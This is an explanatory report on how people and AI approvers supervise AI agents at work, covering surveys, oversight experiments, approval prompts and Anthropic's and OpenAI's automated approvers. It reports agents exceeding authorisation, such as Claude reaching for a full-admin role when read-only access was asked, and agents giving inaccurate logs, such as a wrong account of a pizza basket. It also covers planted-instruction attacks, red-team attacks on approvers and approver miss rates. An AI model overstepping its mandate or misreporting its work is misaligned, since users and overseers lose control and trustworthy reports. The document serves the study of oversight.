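The sample also leans toward people who direct others, since about two-thirds of respondents were managers or senior leaders. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has some interest in a dramatic result. But its figures on supervision are unflattering to its customers. Among regular AI users who had heard of agents, half said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI.

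### Engineers with five agents

At Daytona, an AI startup, each of the 16 engineers oversees about five agents, and the chief executive says they no longer write code, according to Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider. Qaiser Habib, who heads engineering in Canada for the data company Snowflake, also works with five agents. He spends 20 to 30 hours a week with them, or four to six hours per agent, according to Al Jazeera's *The new boss at work may not be human*, which is at least half of a 40-hour week.

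By the fan-out formula, if five agents keep an engineer fully busy, each agent works unattended for four minutes per minute of attention. The columnist Pilita Clark (2026) reports in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* that Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises companies on the future of work, has learnt to run no more than two or three agents at once because of the mental load. The formula leaves out this load. In BCG's survey, 41% of regular AI users said AI had added to their mental strain, although 67% said they enjoyed their work more.

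Sinda Khenine, an engineer at the appliance maker Electrolux who manages both people and agents, told Business Insider that agents can be more demanding. She has to choose the models, give them rules and background, check their results, decide whether to rerun a job, and combine the output of several agents. Agents have let her build a company on her own, which she says would otherwise have been ten times harder. But most of her effort now goes into coordination, although she became an engineer because she liked building things.

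### More responsibility for the same pay

The workers Entrepreneur describes took on this role without a raise or a new title, and they remain accountable for whatever their agents produce. These are individual stories, so they can't show how common this is. An article in the journal *Occupational Medicine* suggests why it might be common. According to TechRadar's *New report on AI adoption warns workers could face more complex responsibilities*, employers think the job is easier once AI does the routine part, so they don't raise pay, but they don't see the added work of checking and correcting the AI. The journal article warns of this problem but does not measure pay.

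An accounts clerk who used to type 200 records and now checks the ones an agent types would still be responsible for a wrong bank account, but the company could easily see only that the job takes fewer hours.

Employers may also give the agent credit for what the worker did. In Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?*, a healthcare analyst called Aubrey describes a project that took her over a year, with a little help from Claude. Her manager told senior leaders that she had built it in a minute with AI, and later cited the presentation in a negative review. Deepak, who works in IT, told his managers that he used agents for routine coding. They began to credit the agents with everything he did well, and his expected promotion was delayed. Stories like these give workers a reason to hide how much of their work is supervising agents, which would make surveys on the subject less reliable.

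Some companies do pay more. The software maker ClickUp told Fortune (2026) that it gives about five performance awards a month, including shares, and that over the past year it has favoured employees who use AI to get outsized results. But ClickUp has given these awards since 2022, so the recent change affected who wins them more than it raised anyone's pay. The awards are also for large improvements to a workflow, not for careful checking that prevents a loss.

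### Inside the AI companies

AI companies' staff have the newest agents and spend far more on them than other firms could. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In a securities filing that month, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The agents in SWE-chat wrote about 55% of the code that programmers kept.

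The share of code that agents write is a poor measure of how much of the job they do, because an agent can write every line of a program and still need a person to correct it several times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives more informative figures because they cover whole tasks. Agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

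Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned that some of the rise in the success rate may come from changes in what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). If researchers learn which jobs agents are good at and delegate those, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. It could also fall if people hand over harder work as agents get better.

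OpenAI's September post, also titled *Research acceleration*, reported that over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear result, which may leave out the work that is hardest to check.

Researchers at OpenAI seem to run a great many agents in large part because of how the company counts them. About two thirds ran four or more at once at peak times, but the company's September figures for simultaneous agents included subagents, which other agents start, so a researcher at such a peak may have been dealing directly with only one or two. By October, agents were doing about 46 hours of work per researcher per calendar day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Since agents can run through the night, that averages fewer than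 two agents working at any moment.

People at OpenAI still choose what to work on, judge the results and decide whether to release a system, but the ideas may no longer come from people alone. Researchers working on the first stage of training credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Colleagues working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

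Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the agents they are measuring. Still, Anthropic made its claim in a legal document, where a false statement carries penalties, and OpenAI disclosed the kinds of work its agents mostly fail at. It is harder to tell whether other companies will follow, since most have neither engineers who build agents for a living nor a budget of thousands of dollars per person per day.

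### Middle managers

Middle managers already spend much of the day supervising other people's work, so agents change their job differently, since they can take over the reporting and coordination that connects teams to executives. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese AI company 01.AI and used to head Google's business in China, makes this argument in *AI agents need middle managers too*, an October 2026 commentary. No executive can read every document or speak to every employee, so managers condense what happens below them and pass it up, and each layer loses some of it. Lee argues that an AI system can read the meeting transcripts, customer requests and shared documents directly, which makes much of that relaying unnecessary.

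His own company has such a system, which his colleagues call "Kai-Fu's Boss AI". It once found that two teams had spent three months building the same feature without anyone noticing, the kind of overlap a good middle manager is supposed to catch.

Lee expects companies to have fewer layers. Executives would sit above "directly responsible individuals", each of whom owns one product, market or major risk from start to finish and directs agents to do the work. Some middle managers would move into these jobs and keep the parts of management that depend on judgement, trust and accepting the consequences of a decision.

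He admits that similar predictions have failed. In 1958 two management scholars forecast that computers would eliminate middle management by the 1980s. In the early 2000s Google tried to do without managers, and Larry Page, one of its founders, was soon overwhelmed by expense reports and personnel disputes. The managers came back within months. Agents would now help with the expense reports, which are among the office tasks in OSWorld 2.0 that they are learning to finish, but not with the disputes.

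OpenAI offers a small piece of evidence that agents can replace some coordination between people. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. However, technical support is much simpler than running a department.

Lee writes that managers become more valuable as AI takes on more work. In 聯合新聞網's *李開復預言新時代*, an interview for a Taiwanese newspaper, he said more bluntly that the number of managers who only pass messages up and down could fall sharply. Both can be true if a company keeps a few managers and gives each more to decide. At 01.AI, people who lead AI teams on important projects can earn triple stock awards if they do well and may lose them if they don't. The evidence for the wider forecast is thin because it comes mainly from the experience of one chief executive whose company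 sells AI.

Managers appear to be good at directing agents. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people in management had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. Skill at delegating may explain this result. But the study counted a user's confirmation as evidence of success, and managers may simply be more likely to say when they are satisfied.

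Companies may also have to change how they grade managers. Many set a manager's pay and seniority partly by the number of people who report to them, as Pilita Clark points out, and a manager whose staff are replaced by agents has fewer reports and possibly a harder job. Kit Krugman, who runs human resources at the software company Altana, told her that if everyone in a company directs agents, one could argue that everyone has management responsibilities and should be paid for them. An employer that accepted this would need another way to distinguish managers from their staff.

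## Why people miss agents' mistakes

People had trouble supervising automated work long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are rare and hard. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary work, but automation has removed the daily practice that kept up that skill.

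The operator also knows less about the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who steps in only when an alarm sounds lacks that knowledge. An accounts clerk who reads "200 records updated" once a month probably won't remember that a haulage firm changed its name in March, which someone typing supplier records every day might.

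### Attention and trust

Bainbridge described two further problems. One is vigilance decline, the loss of attention in people who watch for something that rarely happens. Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, had shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive in this way for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore used automatic alarms, but then somebody had to notice when an alarm was broken. Some managers made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

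The other is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's wrong output because it looks right or is usually right. An over-reliant clerk may look at a wrong account number and accept it. Bainbridge thought this was hard to avoid when a company had installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, who then had no good basis for overruling it.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't fully apply to office agents. Plant operators often had minutes or seconds to react, while the clerk can check the records the next day, and she thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Faults in a plant were rare, while even good agents fail to finish most of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0. People who check agents at leisure, knowing that errors are common, should do much better than plant operators, but in recent experiments they still missed many errors.

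### Checking a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

Participants ran the agent on three jobs at once. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and retry. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

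| Task | Attempts with a wrong final result |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 1 of 9 |
| Save a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the aquarium's youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

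The pizza order is an example of a wider difficulty. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users must either rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or read through the record of its steps. Because that record is long, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising it and asked participants to judge whether finished answers were correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each design was tested on different questions, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the questions were.

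People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can open the right page and then misread a price. Suppose an agent's answers are right half the time, and its steps look sensible in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 85% of those that end in a wrong one. Seeing sensible steps should then raise a reviewer's estimate that the answer is right only from 50% to 53%. The reviewers' mistake is understandable, since a human colleague who knows where to look can usually also copy a number correctly.

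A list of steps also leaves out what the agent didn't do. When the agent got the tuna list wrong, it had usually never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section. One participant in a later session said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the checklist, with links from each requirement to the matching screenshot and text. Twelve new people each judged four answers with it and four with the old display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. They reached the right verdict in 37 of 48 cases (77%) with the new interface and 35 (73%) with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they accepted all 24 right answers with the new interface and 22 with the old one.

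When participants found an error, they found it faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence in the wrong verdict rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, possibly because the interface put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be chance, and the rise in confidence is only slightly more than chance would easily explain.

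An earlier experiment with a 2023 version of GPT-4 provides some support for the finding about confidence. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people could research the model's answers online, and they grew more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

People may also catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use than they did in the study. Participants could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which several said they would not bother to do in ordinary life.

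### When the checks pass and the work is wrong

Programmers have better checking tools than people who compare aquarium prices, but they still miss mistakes that the tools don't flag. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and an agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

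Participants easily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but much of the extra checking could not have exposed the mistake. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Counting the digits in account numbers is similarly unhelpful for the clerk.

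Participants' tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. In five of these, participants didn't understand what the evidence meant, and in another four they saw the problem but didn't manage to fix it.

The researchers also recorded gaze with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch, to see whether these would distinguish careful supervision from careless. The heart and breathing measures did not differ between defects people fixed and defects they missed. Some gaze patterns differed across the whole group, but the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Time was more informative. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, and they spent a larger share of the longer sessions not typing. Some of the extra time must have gone into the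 repair itself, so it isn't a pure measure of care.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from just six people, so the test needs repeating with a larger group. If the result holds, one correct task is enough to restore people's trust in the agent.

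Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after they had seen how their earlier solutions actually performed. They did not check more often in the second half, but their tests were better targeted. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while frequent use of agents made no difference. These rates depend on which defects the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

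### Which decisions deserve a person's attention

In those experiments, people reviewed finished work. With approval prompts, they make a judgement earlier and usually much faster. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole job.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But there are other signs of inattention. In Anthropic's test of human reviewers against an AI approver, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts disabled.

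*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Developers who treat approvals as a sign of satisfaction could therefore misread them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that if companies train agents on such signals, the agents could learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people will approve. They do not measure this effect.

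Plans and permission prompts also give people very different things to judge. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted, while a typical permission prompt shows one line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares products and concludes that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give reviewers the most information, while single-command prompts, the most common kind in practice, give them the least.

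Still, the gap between 3% and 39% overstates the difference in care. Users often reject a plan to improve it, and they may send back a safe one because they want the work done in another order.

More information helps people refuse dangerous requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 agent requests, half of them unsafe. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has filled it with the raw invoice rows.

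People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24% when they saw the user's original instruction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect. The fuller display took about 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and people found it much more demanding.

The fuller display prevents about 31 unsafe approvals in every 100 unsafe requests and adds about 17 seconds to every request, safe or not. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, people would have to spend roughly 15 extra hours reading to prevent one bad approval. If the software asks only about risky actions, and one in 20 of those is unsafe, preventing one bad approval would take about 18 extra minutes. The advantage of asking less often is probably larger than this estimate, because people would be unlikely to read their three-thousandth prompt as carefully as Hossain's volunteers read twelve.

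This supports Shi and DiFranzo's proposal to keep prompts for changes that are hard to undo. The clerk should also review the plan, because the clerk knows things about the suppliers that the agent doesn't. But a good plan doesn't guarantee a correct result. The people who trusted Magentic-UI because its process was reasonable made the mistake of judging the result by the process, and so did some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. After approving the plan, the clerk still has to check the finished records, starting with those where an error would do the most harm.

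### The strain of supervising several tools

Careful checking is tiring. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, for a study published in March 2026, those whose use of AI required a lot of supervision reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, *'AI brain fry' is real*, Fortune, 2026). The researchers call mental fatigue from using or supervising AI beyond one's capacity "brain fry". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) listed people who use multiple tools or supervise multiple agents among those most at risk.

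Workers surveyed said they were more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with four or more. Some described a "fog" or said they made more small mistakes. If they are right about the mistakes, a tired reviewer misses more errors and then gets more tired repairing them later. The survey can't confirm this because it relies on self-reports from one point in time. Workers with many tools may also simply have more demanding jobs.

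According to the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, the same survey found less burnout among people who used AI for routine and repetitive tasks, but not less mental fatigue. Handing dull work to AI may therefore make a job more pleasant without making it less tiring.

People may miss agents' mistakes because supervising an AI adds to their workload. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment on reading code in which an AI assistant raised programmers' workload, regardless of code size or the programmer's experience. They still had to understand the code, and they also had to manage the assistant and compare its explanation with their own. Bainbridge reported a similar result from a 1980 study, in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer only added to their work.

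Being responsible for the result makes supervision more tiring. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it." The people who take the job most seriously may therefore tire faster than those who click through the prompts.

### Would better displays solve the problem?

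A designer could reply that people would catch these mistakes if the software presented them properly. The best evidence for this is the drop in unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%, and companies that still show one-line prompts could easily improve them.

In the same experiment, most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. Hossain and colleagues also tested a plain chronological log of the same facts. People who used it approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 29 of 120 for those with the redesigned display, a difference that could be chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. The exercise lasted 20 minutes, and every second request was unsafe. Real supervisors see far fewer, and vigilance declines when unsafe requests are rare.

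The evidence is even less favourable for reviewing finished work. The improved interface for Magentic-UI saved people time, but they caught no more wrong answers with it and were more confident in the ones they missed. A display built from the agent's own account of its work repeats the errors in that account and makes them easier to believe. Some kinds of help do improve reviewers' judgement, but a neater display alone doesn't seem to.

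Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but argue that they are not enough. Screen design can't cure the tiredness of a long session or give reviewers expertise they lack. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work, and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Most of these ideas come from other fields, and their paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents.

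Planted errors might keep people alert as well as test them, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked better just after a visible failure. But if the effect fades after one success, a company would have to plant errors very often. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to hold the operator's attention, because the operator would stop trusting it. Errors that the company plants and then removes do less damage, but they still take the reviewer's time.

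In 1983, when computer screens were new in control rooms, Bainbridge noted that a display that is ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones. She also wondered how much operators would learn from information so clear that they never had to think about it. Engineers proposed showing target values so that operators could compare them with the real ones. She replied that a computer able to work out the target values should also be able to do the monitoring.

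## AI systems that supervise agents in place of people

AI approvers answer approval prompts in the user's place. The two best-documented are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. Both companies built theirs because people approved nearly every prompt or switched the prompts off.

OpenAI uses a separate agent to review the main agent's actions, rather than having the main agent check its own. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main agent is under pressure to finish the user's task and may treat a limit as an obstacle to get around. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether a proposed action should go ahead.

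### What the approver checks

Most actions never reach the approver. Claude Code lets routine steps such as reading a project file go ahead and sends riskier ones for review. Codex works inside a sandbox, where ordinary software limits which files the agent can change and blocks internet access. Auto-review handles requests to go beyond those limits.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the approver receives the user's messages and the actions Claude requests. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations, which might lead the approver to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, where attackers can plant instructions. When Anthropic included both, the approver got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

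OpenAI's Auto-review gets more information. According to its manual page, *Auto-review*, the approver receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the results of the agent's earlier actions. The approver can also look up missing facts itself. Neither company's approver receives the agent's private reasoning.

If the clerk's agent tries to cancel a payment using a reference number the clerk never mentioned, Auto-review could check the earlier steps to see where the number came from, but Auto mode's approver couldn't tell whether the agent had looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this weakness in return for better protection against planted instructions.

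Both approvers weigh how much harm an action could do and whether the user authorised it. Auto mode refuses many actions by default, such as sending sensitive data outside the company or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift many of these refusals with a specific request, but not with a general one. For example, Anthropic says that asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. In another case, someone at the company asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The approver blocked the attempt because it went beyond the request.

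By the same logic, "update the 200 supplier records" covers a new address but probably not deleting a dozen records that look like duplicates. It also covers entering a wrong account number, since the clerk asked for account numbers to be entered. The approver checks permission and doesn't verify the work, and in Claude Code it wouldn't have the invoice to compare the number with.

Auto mode's approver works in two passes. A fast pass answers only yes or no and leans towards refusing. Anything it flags gets a slower pass in which the model reasons before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast pass alone would have wrongly refused 8.5%, and the two together refused 0.4%. In exchange for fewer needless refusals, Anthropic accepted that the slower pass would let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the miss rate was 6.6%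 with the fast pass alone and 17% with both.

### What follows a refusal

When the approver refuses an action, it usually gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Codex also tells its agent not to pursue the same result by other means. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Users can overrule a refusal, but in Codex this covers only one retry of that exact action, and the approver can still refuse if the company's policy forbids it.

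Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how rarely this reaches a person with a count based on OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent proposed an action | 10,000 |
| The action stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review | 9,280 |
| The action went to the approver | 720 |
| The approver refused | 7 |
| The agent continued by a safer path after a refusal | 4 |
| The agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

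With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three questions. OpenAI warns that the ratios depend on the work and on how tightly the company restricts the sandbox.

The count measures interruptions, though, and is little evidence of safety. In a separate test, Auto-review refused 0.9% of actions that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 actions, which matches the count of seven. All seven refusals could therefore have been needless, or some could have prevented an accident that a user would have allowed.

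Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure how well the approver, Auto-review, catches them, so OpenAI invented test cases. Auto-review refused the agent's action in 90.3% of the invented cases in which an agent tried to do more than the user wanted, such as sending data to the wrong place or making an irreversible change.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

The most direct comparison with people comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor in 2026. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered permission prompts. In each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic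 then gave the same commands to auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode refused 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode refused | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The people refused 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the commands it caught. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Commands that were hard for the model to recognise seem to have been hard for people too.

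Auto mode caught dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session lasted, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session and don't track anyone as they tired. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

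The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, but they didn't know their approvals mattered. Someone working on their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. Hossain's volunteers, who had only the requests to judge, refused 45% of unsafe ones on conventional prompts, though they saw such requests far more often than real users do.

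Anthropic sells the product it was testing, although the vendor collected the human results. More importantly, the commands were clearly dangerous, which favors a model trained on many such commands. The 89% figure is weaker evidence about actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

### When the danger is less obvious

The 52 real cases from March are closer to that problem. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It relied on something in the conversation that resembled permission without checking whether that permission covered the action.

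With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so it can't show how auto mode compares with people. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a large improvement for users who had switched the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully.

Outside researchers have found a higher miss rate on harder material. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed about four out of five actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). They describe their tasks as a different kind of work from Anthropic's, so the two results don't conflict. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking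 it and shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the approver more information about the systems it protects. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had not seen some of these attacks, so it could not have tuned auto mode to those.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, found a modest benefit. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, which ran on another company's model, and in 19.7% with no approver.

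### Harm in real sessions

Tests with invented commands can't show what happens when people use agents for their own work, so Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had already flagged these sessions for review, and the users had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious harm.

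Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of harm that Anthropic tested.

The comparison has three weaknesses, all of which could bias it in favour of auto mode. First, users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. Second, the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety software flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm overall. Third, the approver's typical mistake is to treat something as agreed to by the user when it wasn't. A model that grades the sessions could make the same mistake and so miss some of the harm that auto mode let through.

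Still, the controlled test supports the same conclusion and has none of these problems, because both received the same commands. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that auto mode is safer than the way most people use approval prompts. They don't show that it is safer than a careful person, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the approver asks a person

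An AI approver can also pass doubtful actions to the user. Yan (August 2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who work outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the job, including reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

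In one experiment, one group of participants approved or refused each of an agent's 18 actions. For another group, an AI approver allowed 8 of the actions and sent the other 10 to the participant to decide. Those 10 included all 7 actions that went too far, and participants approved 46% of the 7, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. The approver reduced the time from 142 seconds to 120, but it didn't prevent more overreach, because participants still made the final decision.

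The 46% figure looks worse than it is because it includes an unrequested phone call to the airport, which most participants approved and which does little harm. Without that call, the figure drops to 40%. But 16 of 44 participants also approved the permanent deletion of an old work file.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. They judged only a few short, plain-language descriptions that named the data, the recipient or the amount of money. An accounts clerk is more like them than like a programmer reading commands, so 13.6% is probably too pessimistic an estimate for the clerk.

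### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March as a preview for teams, and all Claude Code users could choose it from 10 July. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, for the news site 9to5Mac, that auto mode became the default on 14 August, at first for new sessions on individual and team plans. Large organisations kept manual approval for longer so that their administrators could review the change.

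The newest versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some got a message asking if they wanted to switch.

The change then spread beyond programming. In September, Anthropic merged Cowork, its agent for office tasks, with its ordinary chatbot, and promised users in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, "You keep the final say." On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on individual and team plans. An automated check would allow safe actions and block risky ones while Claude looked for another approach.

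For people like the clerk, the October change matters more than the August one because it covers the apps in which they would hand over office work. But the evidence for it is weaker. Anthropic says its published data covers only Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. Mistakes in office work are also often harder to undo than mistakes in code.

When OpenAI's Codex needs to operate an app on the user's screen, the request for access still goes to the user, even with Auto-review switched on. Anthropic's October change may not leave that decision to a person.

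### What the user still decides

Users of auto mode make fewer decisions during the work and more before and after it. They can tell Claude not to do something, and the approver treats that as a ban until they lift it. They can also write fixed rules that always stop the agent or always prompt the user. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen, because a ban stated in conversation can get lost in a long session. Company administrators can name the systems the approver should trust and set some limits that user approval can't override.

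But people don't seem very good at deciding such rules in advance. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was about to act. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and overall they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the assistant was already under control.

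Experienced users keep similar kinds of actions for human review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but switches out of it when Claude reviews a colleague's code and checks each comment before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto approves every step by hand when Claude is working on live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Anthropic selected these satisfied customers, but their habits match its own advice.

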